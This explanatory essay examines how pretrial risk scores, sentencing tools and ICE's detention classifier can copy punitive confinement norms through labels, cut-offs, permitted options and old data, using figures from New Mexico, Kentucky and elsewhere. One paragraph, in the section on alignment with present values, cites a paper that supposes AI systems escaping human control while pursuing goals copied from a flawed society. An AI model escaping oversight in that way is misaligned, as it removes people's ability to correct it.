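# Punitive confinement norms in AI used in criminal justice

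## How confinement is used today and how software can take over its norms

Confinement is the standard response of modern states to serious crime. Courts use it to punish people and to hold the accused until trial, and prison staff use a stricter form, isolation in a cell, to manage people already inside. *Global Prison Trends 2026* (Penal Reform International and the Thailand Institute of Justice, 2026) puts the world's prison population at 11.7 million on any given day. In a growing number of places, officials use software to help make these decisions. This is usually a risk assessment tool, a formula or model that scores how likely a person is to be rearrested, miss court or commit violence. Researchers have also begun to ask language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in words, to decide criminal sentences.

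Developers train such software on records from courts, police and prisons, and often judge it by how well it fits those records. The records reflect a confinement norm, which is what courts and prisons ordinarily do, and treat as acceptable, when they lock people up. Software that copies this norm may do some good by making decisions more consistent if the norm is sound, but if later generations come to regard parts of it as cruel, the software will have helped prolong that cruelty.

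### Three practices and their scale

Pretrial detention means holding an accused person in jail before any conviction. Fair and Walmsley (2025), in *World Pre-trial/Remand Imprisonment List*, counted more than three million prisoners under a slightly wider definition, which also includes people convicted but not yet sentenced and some awaiting the result of an appeal. They make up 32% of the world's prisoners, and their number has grown by almost 39% since about 2000.

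Solitary confinement means holding a prisoner alone for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. The Mandela Rules, the United Nations' minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, define it as prolonged when it lasts more than 15 days in a row. Solitary Watch (2023), a campaigning organisation, put the number of people in solitary confinement in the United States on a given day in 2019 at 122,840, about 6% of everyone in prison or jail. Reason's *Nearly 50,000 People Were Held in Solitary Confinement in the U.S* (2022) gives a much lower figure of 41,000 to 48,000 for July 2021, from a survey by Yale Law School's Liman Center and an association of prison directors. According to The Journalist's Resource, most of the gap exists because the Yale survey does not cover local jails and Solitary Watch uses a broader definition. Isolation in prisons seems to have become less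 common, since Prison Legal News reports an estimate of 80,000 to 100,000 for 2014, when every jurisdiction used it. By July 2021, three states reported that they held no one in isolation.

There is no agreed definition of a long sentence. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Long Sentences by the Numbers* defines it as a court-imposed term of ten years or more, regardless of the time actually served, and reports that 63% of people in American state prisons had such a sentence in 2020. *A Matter of Life* (Nellis and Barry, 2025) counted 194,803 people serving life in the United States in 2024, or one prisoner in six. This count includes people with terms of 50 years or more. The report's publisher, the Sentencing Project, campaigns for shorter sentences, but the numbers come from prison departments.

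The 63% is easy to misread, because people with long sentences made up only 16% of those entering state prison in 2020, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Task Force on Long Sentences Key Research Findings* (2023). Their share of the prison population is larger because they stay longer. As an invented example, suppose 100 people enter prison each year, of whom 16 serve 20 years and 84 serve two. Once the population stabilizes, the first group fills 320 places and the second 168, so about two in three prisoners have a long sentence. This matters when training a model on sentencing records, because the usual sentence looks much longer in a file of people now in prison than in a file of people sentenced this year.

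The usual sentence also varies between countries. Nellis and Barry estimate that the United States has about 4% of the world's population and 83% of the people serving life without parole. *Why Care About Mass Incarceration?*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, notes that Germany's Constitutional Court prohibits that sentence even for murder. A model trained only on American records would treat life without parole as ordinary, though it is rare elsewhere.

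### What confinement is for

Writers on punishment usually give four reasons for it. Retribution is the claim that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to the wrong they did. Deterrence uses the fear of punishment to discourage both the offender and other people from committing crimes. Incapacitation prevents crime by physically confining the person expected to commit it. Rehabilitation aims to change offenders so that they can rejoin society, which is the hope behind the word "penitentiary". According to an essay in Inquest, a magazine critical of mass incarceration, it usually fails badly.

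Each purpose of confinement requires different facts. A judge who sentences by desert needs to know what the defendant did and does not need a forecast of rearrest. Incapacitation depends entirely on a forecast, so risk assessment tools suit it well, as does selective incapacitation, the policy of holding longest the people most likely to offend again. Retribution does not apply before trial, because nobody has yet proved that the accused did anything. The remaining purposes are incapacitation and bringing the accused to court.

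### The case that present practice is a mistake

In a Washington Post essay published on 26 September 2010, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah listed the American prison system first among four candidates for condemnation by future generations. He found in it all three of his signs that a practice is heading for condemnation: people have already heard the arguments against it; its defenders tend to invoke tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral counter-argument; and its supporters practise what he called strategic ignorance, as people who ate slave-grown sugar did when they avoided thinking about where it came from. The Capital Times ran a shortened version of the essay as *How the Future Will Judge Our Moral Failings* (2010).

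Two of the signs fit well. The arguments against prison are familiar, and ignorance about it is easy to document. No published count had combined solitary confinement in American prisons and jails until Solitary Watch's in 2023. The second sign fits less well. Appiah claimed that people defend the *conditions* of incarceration by pointing to costs and administrative difficulty, but people also defend imprisonment itself on the moral grounds of retribution and protecting future victims. In an interview from the same month, Big Think's *We Should Be Ashamed of Our Prisons*, Appiah answered the argument from protection by saying that the vast majority of American prisoners were inside for non-violent drug offences and posed no great threat to anyone. He gave no figures for this claim, though much of his reply depends on it.

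The signs also have a problem as a test. Appiah drew them from practices that did end in disgrace, and he did not check how many others showed the same signs and survived. In a passage quoted by the blogger rfmcdonald, he acknowledged that it is hard to tell in real time between movements like abolition and movements like prohibition, which later look misguided. Drinking in 1910 arguably showed all three signs, so they are a reason to look harder at a practice but not much more.

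In *Not Justice*, Maring (2023) argues that prison today is a moral failure, a term he takes from the philosopher Lisa Tessman. A moral failure is an act that violates an important value so gravely that gains elsewhere cannot fully make up for it, even when every other choice would have been worse. Maring gives three reasons. First, prison exposes people to cruelty that no court ordered. In one survey of 14 American prisons, 20% of inmates had suffered physical violence within six months. Second, prison distorts the message that punishment is meant to send, because a community that tolerates such cruelty tells the prisoner, and everyone watching, something terrible about its values. Third, prison hinders people who have done wrong from making the amends they owe, even when the prison is decent.

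Maring's case depends mostly on the first argument, and the evidence for it is old. His main American surveys date from 1996 to 2007 and cover a few regions, though he thinks that prisoners underreport abuse and that the true rates are higher. He concedes that the argument would fail if prisons became humane. He doubts that they will, partly because, as the legal philosopher David Luban observed, people judge right and wrong by what they have come to regard as normal, so they learn to accept violence as it becomes normal. Luban was writing about torture by interrogators, and Maring extends the point to prison officers. It applies equally to developers who use normal practice as their standard of correctness.

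Maring accepts that some people cannot currently be trusted in society and that something like a prison is the only way to keep them apart. Restorative justice, in which offender and victim work out concrete amends with a mediator, will not fully replace prison. It may do harm in cases of domestic violence, since abusers often use apology as a tool. He accepts prison as a last resort, once a society has taken reasonable steps to prevent crime and has tried the less terrible alternatives. By that standard, much of today's confinement is unjustified, though some is justified.

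### The case for confinement

Defenders of prison are right to begin with the fact that a person in a cell cannot attack anyone outside it. Nellis and Barry, who oppose long sentences, cite a federal figure that 66% of people leaving American prisons are rearrested within three years. An arrest is not a conviction, and some of these arrests will be for minor matters. Even so, a group with that rearrest rate would have committed some crimes if its members had been free during their sentences, and the people harmed would have had as strong a claim on the state as the prisoners do.

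Current practice also has democratic authority behind it. The Council on Criminal Justice notes that American lawmakers lengthened sentences between the 1970s and the early 1990s, as communities went through severe spikes in violent crime. Reformers have struggled to undo this, and *Why Care About Mass Incarceration?* begins with the admission that they face "long and dispiriting odds". Maring responds that politicians stir up the resentment they then satisfy, and he cites research in which public punitiveness rises and falls with the way leaders talk about crime. This argument has some merit, but it could be used to discount almost any vote. A programmer who softened a sentencing tool because he thought voters had been manipulated would be making a decision that belongs to the voters.

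Prison also has a historical defense. For many crimes it replaced execution and flogging, and unlike execution it leaves the offender alive, with some chance to learn and return home. The philosopher Will MacAskill doubts that the change was as merciful as it looks. In an interview quoted in Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he asks whether you would rather spend four years in jail or receive 20 lashes. He would choose the lashes, thinks you probably would too, and concludes that prison does more harm but hides it better. The question is a fair test of how much a sentence hurts, but it leaves out public safety. The case for incapacitation is that some people should be kept away from the public, which flogging doesn't do.

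Much of this dispute is about how much confinement is justified. Evidence that confinement prevents some crime does not show that the thirtieth year of a sentence prevents much. Nellis and Barry report that some states cut their prison populations by as much as 46% between 2013 and 2022 without an increase in crime, and that people released after life sentences reoffend at much lower rates than other released prisoners. Nearly two-fifths of those serving life are 55 or older. They also cite research finding that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity. Incapacitation is a strong reason to hold a violent man at 25 but a weak one at 80. The norm is therefore most likely to be mistaken where it supports more confinement than its purpose justifies, and even a defender of prison can accept this.

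### Four ways into the machine

Software can reproduce the unsound parts of a norm along with the sound ones. This could happen, for example, if a county commissioned a tool to advise its judges on whom to detain before trial.

The developers first need a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as rearrest or the sentence a judge gave. If the label is past decisions, the model reproduces the norm behind them, because the best prediction is whatever judges usually did. The county's files record what people did after release, but little or nothing about how detention harmed them, such as through the loss of a job or a flat. A model trained on these files to predict rearrest cannot take unrecorded harms into account, even though rearrest looks like a more neutral label than past decisions.

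Someone has to choose the cut-off score above which the tool recommends confinement or stricter custody. If a county chooses the cut-off that keeps its jail as full as it was last year, last year's practice becomes the standard, however accurate the tool's predictions are.

The developers also set the permitted options, meaning the recommendations the tool can give. If a defendant keeps missing court because he has no bus fare, a reminder and a bus ticket might solve the problem, but he may well go to jail if the tool can only recommend "release" or "detain". Similarly, a sentencing tool whose options start at the customary minimum can't recommend anything milder, and its users may never notice that milder sentences are missing.

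Finally, software can take over confinement norms through the measure people use to judge its output right or wrong. If the measure is agreement with judges, a model that recommended two years in cases where judges gave ten would look defective, even if a later generation sided with the model. If the measure is rearrest, people can see the error when a released man commits a robbery, but a detained man has no chance to show that he would have harmed nobody. Developers who tune the model to reduce the errors they can see therefore have a reason to push it towards confinement.

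Some of these choices are much easier to undo than others. A county can change a cut-off in an afternoon, but switching to a new label may require years of collecting new records.

### The arithmetic of the cut-off

Where should the cut-off lie? Let p be the chance that a person does harm if released, H the size of that harm, and D the harm done by confinement itself, measured on the same scale. Release then carries an expected harm of p times H. Confinement, if it works perfectly, removes that harm and costs D. So confining the person is worth it only when

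pH > D, which is the same as p > D/H.

The cut-off is therefore D/H.

If the harm a person might do (H) counts as 10 and the harm of confining them (D) counts as 2, the cut-off is D/H, or 0.2, so the tool should recommend confinement only for people with more than a 20% chance of doing the harm. If D is 0.5, the cut-off falls to 0.05. About 19 in 20 of the people just above that cut-off would have harmed no one, but the rule is to confine them all. If D is 0, the cut-off is also 0, so any risk justifies confinement, and almost everyone poses some risk. Changing the weight on the harm of confinement changes whom the tool recommends confining, even though the people and the predictions about them stay the same.

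Leaving D out of the calculation in effect sets it to zero, even if nobody has decided that prisoners' suffering is worthless. This is easily done when the files have no column for D. In practice, budgets, law and the number of cells will keep the cut-off above zero, but budgets and cells reflect the county's costs rather than the harm to the prisoner. Running the formula backwards gives the value of D implied by a county's cut-off. A county that detains people at a 10% chance of a harm of size 10 is treating detention as a harm of 1, whether or not anyone there has thought about it.

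The derivation rests on some large assumptions. Both harms must fit on one scale, although one falls on a possible victim and the other on a person who may be innocent. The estimate of p must be right. Confinement must prevent the harm completely. If it prevents only half, the condition becomes 0.5pH > D, and with H at 10 and D at 2 the cut-off doubles to 0.4. Release and confinement must be the only choices, since a third option that does little harm, such as supervision, could be better than both. D must also include any later crime that confinement causes, for instance by making a person lose his job.

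More fundamentally, the formula weighs only the consequences for one person and his possible victims. Retributivists will object that it leaves out what the person deserves. Those who believe in deterrence will want it to include the crimes that jailing him deters others from committing. And many lawyers would hold that the state may not jail people for crimes they might commit, whatever the result of the formula.

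### Alignment with present values

AI safety researchers call making a system act on the values people intend it to have "alignment", and they usually worry that it will fail. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) worry about what happens if it succeeds. They write in their July 2026 post announcing the paper that aligning powerful AI with society's current values "would risk preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots", and might make them permanent. They distinguish human misuse of AI, AI that escapes control with the wrong goals, and AI that escapes control with goals faithfully copied from a flawed society. They think the field has neglected the last of these, whose dangers include a locked-in status quo and the pursuit of measures that leave out suffering. A cut-off calculated with D at zero is a small example of such a measure.

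Their argument is about the future and has no experiment behind it. It concerns systems beyond human control, and no bail score is such a system. Their scheme treats punishment only as a form of misuse by governments. The worry still applies to courts and prisons, because a system needs neither great power nor independence to copy a norm. A simple formula can do it if its developers fitted it to old files and busy officials trust it. Defenders of present practice may accept all this and still ask whose values the software should follow instead, since it is much easier to suspect that a norm is wrong than to prove it.

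## Risk scores and detention before trial

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, report that more than two-thirds of the people in American jails are awaiting trial, and the law presumes them innocent. Many are there because they could not afford bail. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, describe a New Mexico man accused of murder who spent two years and four months in jail because he could not afford a $250,000 bond, despite uncontradicted evidence that he would not be dangerous if released under strict conditions. The state's supreme court ruled that his detention violated his right to bail. In 2016, voters amended the state constitution to let judges detain dangerous defendants and to prohibit detaining people solely because they could not afford bail.

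At about the same time, courts in New Mexico and several other states adopted risk assessment tools, hoping to make decisions more consistent and evidence-based. The case for the tools is strongest against this background, because a score based on a person's record may be crude, but it does not depend on how much money the person has.

### From a criminal record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment tool that courts use in many parts of the United States. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures backs it through a project called Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. The PSA is a points system simple enough to work out on paper. The project's *How the PSA Works* lists nine inputs: the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, any earlier misdemeanor, felony or violent convictions, any court hearings missed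 in the past two years, any missed before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

The PSA uses these facts to estimate the chance of three outcomes. "Failure to appear" means the person misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest while on release, even if the police only issue a summons. "New violent criminal arrest" means any such arrest for a violent offense.

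Each outcome has its own point total. Four of the facts count towards failure to appear, seven towards new arrest and five towards new violent arrest, counting combinations such as being both under 21 and charged with violence. Facts more closely associated with the outcome in past cases get more points. The totals for failure to appear and new arrest are each converted to a score from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The total for new violent arrest is converted to a flag that is either present or absent.

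Suppose the police arrest a man of 30 for theft while an earlier charge is still pending. He once served a prison term for a non-violent felony, and he missed a hearing last year. His pending charge, his conviction and the missed hearing all raise his score for failure to appear. Those three facts and the prison term also raise his score for new arrest. The pending charge and the conviction count towards the violence flag as well. None of the nine facts concerns his job, his children or whether he has a way to get to court.

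The scores contain some of the confinement norm. One of the nine facts is an earlier sentence to incarceration, so a man whom a strict judge once sent to jail gets more points than a man who did the same thing but got probation from a lenient judge. The labels also record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. But any recommendation to jail someone with a score of 6 comes from a separate document, not from the score itself.

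### From a score to a recommendation

Before a court starts using the PSA, local officials write a table called a release conditions matrix, which matches each combination of scores to a recommendation. Milder recommendations might include hearing reminders or regular check-ins with a supervision officer, while stricter ones might include drug tests or a GPS tracker.

In Bernalillo County, which contains Albuquerque, the top category of the table is called "Detain if Constitutional Conditions are Met". A defendant is placed in it if his score for either failure to appear or new arrest is 6, or if both scores are 5. The judge should then hold a hearing on whether the state constitution permits detention and, if it does not, release the defendant under the strictest conditions. Because a 6 on either score is enough, a very high chance of missing court is as much a reason to consider detention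 under this table as a very high chance of another arrest.

Moore and colleagues report that New Jersey and San Francisco, by contrast, use the PSA to recommend detention. The tool's sponsors now oppose this. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research writes that a recommendation of detention "has no place" in the table, because jailing someone before trial is a serious loss of liberty and requires a proper legal process. According to Moore and colleagues, the sponsors first presented the PSA as a tool for deciding both whom to release and on what conditions, and many courts still read the highest scores as advice to detain.

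So a man who scores 6 may be recommended for jail in one county and for a GPS tracker in the next, although the prediction about him is the same. Most of the confinement norm is therefore in the table, where local officials set the cut-off and the permitted options. A judge may not notice this, because software can combine the two steps. The *PSA Scoring App*, for example, calculates the scores, applies the local table and prepares a single report, in which local policy may seem to have the same authority as a statistical estimate.

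### The highest-risk group in Albuquerque

Moore and colleagues followed 15,134 people whom the police in Bernalillo County arrested for felonies between July 2017 and June 2021, and whom judges released for at least part of the time before their cases ended. They checked whether prosecutors filed new charges for crimes committed during that time. The table shows the most serious new charge for all of these defendants and for the 453 with the worst scores, who had both a 6 for new arrest and the violence flag.

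| Most serious new charge before the case ended | All released felony defendants | Score of 6 and violence flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,388 (82%) | 323 (71%) |
| Non-violent misdemeanor | 744 (5%) | 36 (8%) |
| Non-violent felony | 1,252 (8%) | 43 (9%) |
| Violent misdemeanor | 295 (2%) | 21 (5%) |
| Violent felony | 455 (3%) | 30 (7%) |
| Total | 15,134 | 453 |

The two figures that people quote from this study are the 7% of the group who were charged with a new violent felony and the 71% who were "false positives". False positives here are people who faced no new charge of any kind, so a rule of detaining the whole group would have jailed them for nothing. The remaining 22% faced some lesser charge. If only a violent felony would justify jailing someone in advance, the rule would be wrong about 93% of the group.

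The phrase "false-positive rate" can also mislead, because statisticians normally use it to mean the share of all harmless people whom a test wrongly picks out. By that definition the rate is 323 out of 12,388, or 2.6%. Both numbers are correct. The 2.6% is low because the rule picks out few people, and it would not lessen the harm to the 323 who were wrongly picked out.

The PSA has some predictive value. People in its top group were about twice as likely as the average released defendant to be charged with a new violent felony. New Mexico's legislators had considered bills that would presume people dangerous because of the crime they were accused of, but among those charged with a first-degree felony, 89% had no new charge and 3% were charged with a new violent felony. If a state is going to detain people on a prediction, the PSA is a better guide than the seriousness of the accusation.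 But the county would have had to jail 15 people from the top group to prevent one violent felony charge, and jailing the whole group would have prevented only 30 of the 455 such charges against released defendants.

Arguing reasonably for stricter detention, a spokesperson for New Mexico's governor pointed out that the research counted nearly 100 defendants charged with new violent felonies while on release, and that each charge involved a victim with a family. Many crimes also never lead to charges. Moore and colleagues cite survey estimates that Americans report only 52% of aggravated assaults and 34% of rapes and sexual assaults to the police. But some charges are mistaken. A study of the PSA in Los Angeles found that fewer than a third of arrests before trial had led to a new conviction, though some of the cases were still open. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the true risk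 could be well above or below the 7% estimate.

### Whether a 7% risk is enough

Under the cut-off formula, confinement is worth it only when the chance of harm exceeds D/H, the harm of confinement divided by the harm it would prevent. With a chance of about 0.07, detaining the top group makes sense only if a violent felony is at least 15 times as bad as one person's detention. If the felony's harm is set at 10, the group should be released under the formula when the harm of detention is set at 2, but detained when it is set at 0.5.

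This sum leaves out lesser crimes, which also have victims. If a violent felony counts as 10, a violent misdemeanor or a non-violent felony as 2, and a non-violent misdemeanor as 0.5, then multiplying each weight by that crime's share of the group gives an expected harm of about 0.98 per person, compared with 0.66 from violent felonies alone. Counting the lesser crimes therefore makes detention easier to justify, but only if detention does less than about a tenth of the harm of a violent felony. These weights are invented, and a reader who thinks burglary should count as more than 2 can raise them.

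American law does not specify how much risk a defendant must pose to justify detention before trial. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed preventive detention if it was "carefully limited" and a judge found clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public, but the Court did not define "reasonably" as a percentage. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson asks what statistical risk of future crime, if any, would justify even a short detention.

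### How much harm detention does

Using the formula requires at least a rough idea of D. Moore and colleagues list the usual harms of detention: people lose jobs, housing and relationships, have more trouble preparing a defense, and in some cases plead guilty to crimes they did not commit. They add that even a few days in jail can significantly affect a person's work and health.

It is hard to prove that detention causes these things. Detained people do worse than released people in many ways, but judges detain those who look riskier, so the detained group might have done worse even if released. However, many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are much stricter than others. Among defendants with similar records, those assigned a strict judge are more likely to go to jail, so economists can estimate the effects of jail by comparing their later lives with those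 of defendants assigned a lenient judge.

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) used this method in Philadelphia and Miami. It found that detention made conviction more likely, mostly because more people pleaded guilty. Detention also made people less likely to hold a formal job in later years. It had little net effect on crime, since people committed fewer crimes while in jail but more after their cases ended. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) studied people accused of misdemeanors in Harris County, Texas. Detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty than comparable defendants who were released, and more likely to face new charges later.

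The finding on guilty pleas is a particular problem for the formula because the resulting convictions count against defendants the next time someone calculates their PSA scores. A man who would go home today if he admitted a theft, but would wait two months in jail to contest it, has a strong reason to admit it whether or not he did it.

If detention only moves crime from before the trial to after it, the benefit in the formula is close to zero, and even a small D outweighs it. But the method measures the effect on borderline defendants, whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient one would release. It shows little about people whom every judge would detain, such as a man who has just threatened to kill a witness. The evidence is therefore a good reason to detain fewer medium-risk defendants, but a much weaker reason to release the highest-risk ones.

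### Predictions from old data

The other half of the formula is p, the chance that the person does harm, and old records can inflate it. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson call forecasts based on data from before a reform "zombie predictions." Suppose a county starts sending text reminders and fewer people miss their hearings. A tool fitted to records from before the reminders will overestimate how likely people are to miss court. Counties often adopt a tool alongside other reforms, so their old data may be least reliable just when they begin to depend on it.

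Kentucky's risk tool rated people without a permanent address as high risk, The Intercept (2020) reported, but a local manager of the Bail Project, a charity that pays people's bail, said her homeless clients did return to court when her organization helped them. The PSA's nine facts do not include housing, but a similar problem applies to it, because a hearing the defendant missed when he had no help still counts against him after he gets help.

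A study of Chicago birth cohorts suggests that risk models can greatly overpredict arrests when applied to people born later than those they were built on. Robert Sampson and his co-authors fitted models to people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models used in criminal justice settings* reports that the models overpredicted the younger group's chance of arrest by up to nearly 90%. At that rate, the models would give someone with a true risk of 20% a predicted risk of 38%. The older group had grown up with high crime and the war on drugs, while the younger group came of age as crime was falling and policing was changing. The models overpredicted for every racial group, so a check that only compared racial groups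 with each other could have missed much of the error.

These models predicted arrest over several years of young adulthood. They were not bail models, and the gap may be smaller for a forecast that covers the few months before a trial. The direction of the error also depends on how crime rates change, since a model fitted to years of low crime would underpredict if crime rose. The researchers propose updating the tools more often. Until 2020, New York City predicted missed court dates with a tool that had not been updated since it was built in 2003.

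A scale from 1 to 6 makes this sort of error harder to see than a percentage would. If everyone's risk falls by half, defendants who score 6 can still be riskier than those who score 5, but each score now represents half the risk it did before. A table that recommends detention at 6 will then recommend it for less dangerous people than it used to, which makes the policy stricter without anyone having decided to change it. New Mexico's courts did check the PSA against their own recent cases, and Moore and colleagues got their data from that check.

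### The outcomes nobody sees

Even fresh data would not show what a detained person would have done if released. Guards bring her to the hearing, so nobody learns whether she would have come on her own. This information is therefore missing for the same people whose detention is in question.

Steging and Zbiegień examined how much this matters, using 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from between 2016 and 2020. Among defendants who were denied bail, only 0.01% failed to appear, usually because of an extreme event such as an escape or a death. A model trained on these cases without correction would learn that the people judges considered riskiest nearly always come to court. To avoid this, developers have to estimate what the detained people would have done if released, and every method of doing so relies on an assumption that nobody can check.

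The researchers compared five methods of handling the records of detained people. The first leaves the records alone, which amounts to assuming that everyone in detention would have appeared in court. The second assumes that none of them would have. The third drops these cases. The fourth also drops them but gives extra weight to released people who resemble the detained. The fifth gives each detained person the outcome of the most similar people whom judges released. Each method sounds defensible, but their predictions differed noticeably, sometimes by more than those of three quite different types of model.

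The second method copies the confinement norm most directly. It assumes that everyone detained in the past would have fled, so the model learns to predict judges' decisions and its output is presented as the person's risk. The resulting errors hardly show up in testing. When the researchers tested the models on cases with known outcomes, every combination of model and method scored between about 10 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. A court could not tell from this accuracy measure whether its tool was built on the assumption that past judges were always right. The scores are also very low, though the study was a test of methods on public records and no court used these models.

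The Albuquerque figures have the same gap. The 7% describes people whom judges released after prosecutors had a chance to argue for detention, and the judges may already have detained the most dangerous people with a score of 6. The data can therefore help answer whether the county should detain more people, which was the question in New Mexico, but not whether it should release those it already detains. The only evidence on that second question is indirect. Prosecutors asked to detain 1,411 people whom judges then released, and 4% of them were charged with a new violent felony, compared with 3% of all released defendants. So when judges disagreed with them, prosecutors were not much better than chance at identifying dangerous people. How accurate prosecutors and judges were when they agreed is unknown.

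### What judges did with the scores

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues give the most hopeful estimate of what algorithms could do. They trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that, if it had decided whom to detain, jailing could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing. Their main measure of "crime" was missed court dates, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

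"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" deals with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants partly by using the chance assignment of cases to judges. The researchers began with people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were therefore known, and had the model choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. The model chose better than the stricter judges did. This is good evidence that judges misjudge risk, often by releasing people with very bad records while jailing others who would have come to court. The headline figures also assume that people who stayed in jail would have behaved like released people with similar records.

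The estimate also assumes that judges follow the model's choices, but they are free to ignore them. Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in 2011 and expected judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but according to The Intercept, more than half of this gain had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson told the publication that judges also interpreted the same label differently by race, treating "moderate risk" as close to low for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants.

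A randomized trial of the PSA is consistent with this. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues randomly assigned the cases in which judges saw the scores. Steging and Zbiegień summarize the result as little impact on detention. This is not very surprising, since most of the nine facts are already in the judge's case file. The judges also already had their own cut-off for detention, and the result suggests that the tool does little to spread or weaken the confinement norm, at least when judges are free to ignore it.

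Both critics who fear that scores will take over from judges and reformers who hoped that scores would empty the jails have to explain why judges pay the scores so little attention. A tool's recommendations can still matter, depending on how free officials are to disagree with them. The clearest example comes from outside the criminal courts.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people while the government decides whether to deport them. This detention is civil rather than punitive, and is meant to ensure that people attend their hearings and do not endanger the public. According to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), ICE has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to recommend whom to detain. The government intended the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or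 likely to flee.

The tool could originally recommend four outcomes: detention without bond, detention with the chance of release on bond, release, or referral to a supervisor. The Intercept, drawing on government records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, reports that ICE removed the bond option in 2015. ICE removed the release option in 2017, after Donald Trump took office. From then on, the tool could still classify a person as low risk on every count, but it could not recommend release.

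*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) uses the suddenness of the 2017 change to measure its effect. ICE officers could still release people on their own judgment, but releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers followed the tool's recommendations to detain almost as often as before, even though it now recommended detention for people it would once have recommended releasing. When an officer ordered a release against the recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule it. Unlike judges in Kentucky, who could ignore the score without anyone's approval, ICE officers needed a supervisor to accept their decision.

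The figures from New York are more extreme. The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, who sued ICE over the tool, found that it recommended detention without bond for 53% of low-risk people between 2013 and 2017, and for 97% from June 2017 to September 2019. The local office departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1% of the time. According to the lawsuit, immigration judges later granted release on bond to about 40% of the detainees who came before them, often after weeks or months in detention. These figures come from the plaintiffs and cover one field office, so Hausman's national estimate is a better guide to the size of the effect.

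ICE has said little in public about why it made the change. Its New York spokesperson told The Intercept that she was not familiar with the lawsuit and was not inclined to comment on pending litigation. Formally, the tool only advises and an officer makes the decision. A defender could add that voters had elected a president who promised stricter enforcement, and that an agency may change its policy to match. Evans and Koulish agree that policy drove the recommendations, but they object because the law permits this kind of detention on the basis of a person's risk. The tool still presented its output as a risk assessment when its recommendation no longer depended on risk. If ICE had ordered its officers to stop releasing people, everyone would have known what the policy was and who had made it.

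Hausman writes that the tool never recommended release after the 2017 change. He estimated the effect of that change, and the New York figures end in September 2019, so neither shows which options ICE allows the tool to recommend in 2026.

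## Longer sentences for predicted crimes

After a conviction, a court can confine a person because he deserves punishment and no longer needs a prediction that he will commit more crimes, but many American courts still use predictions. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used risk assessment tools at sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. Some of these tools are meant to spare low-risk people from prison, and others to keep high-risk people there longer. Keeping high-risk people in prison longer is called selective incapacitation, and its best-known formula dates from 1982.

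### The RAND scale

*Selective Incapacitation* (Greenwood and Abrahamse, 1982), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a survey of about 2,100 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas, who reported how many crimes they had committed before their latest arrest. Of those who admitted to robbery, half reported fewer than five robberies a year, but one in ten reported more than 87. If a few people commit that much of the crime, a state could prevent more of it with the same number of cells by holding those few for longer and everyone else for less time.

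To pick out the high-rate men, the researchers gave one point for each of seven facts:

- He had spent more than half of the past two years locked up.
- He had an earlier conviction for the same type of crime.
- He had a juvenile conviction before the age of 16.
- He had been in a state or federal juvenile institution.
- He had used heroin or barbiturates in the past two years.
- He had used them as a juvenile.
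- He had been in work for less than half of the past two years.

A man with four or more points counted as high-rate, and a man with zero or one as low-rate. Among convicted robbers in California, the high-rate group reported an average of 30.9 robberies a year and the low-rate group 2.2.

The researchers then estimated how much crime different sentences would prevent. In their model, λ is the number of crimes a person commits per year when free, q is the chance that any one crime leads to a conviction, J is the chance that a conviction leads to incarceration, and S is the average time served in years. Multiplying q, J and S gives the average time served per crime. Multiplying that by λ gives the time a person spends locked up for each year he spends free. The crime that remains, as a share of what he would commit if nobody ever locked him up, is therefore

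1 / (1 + λqJS).

In Greenwood and Abrahamse's example, offenders commit ten crimes a year while free, 3% of crimes lead to a conviction, half of convictions lead to incarceration, and the average term is two years. Offenders therefore serve an average of 0.03 years per crime. Multiplying this by ten crimes a year gives a λqJS of 0.3, so they commit 1/1.3, or 77%, of the crimes they would commit if they were never incarcerated. Doubling the term to four years would prevent about 1.4 more crimes a year per offender, but only about 0.1 for someone who commits two crimes a year.

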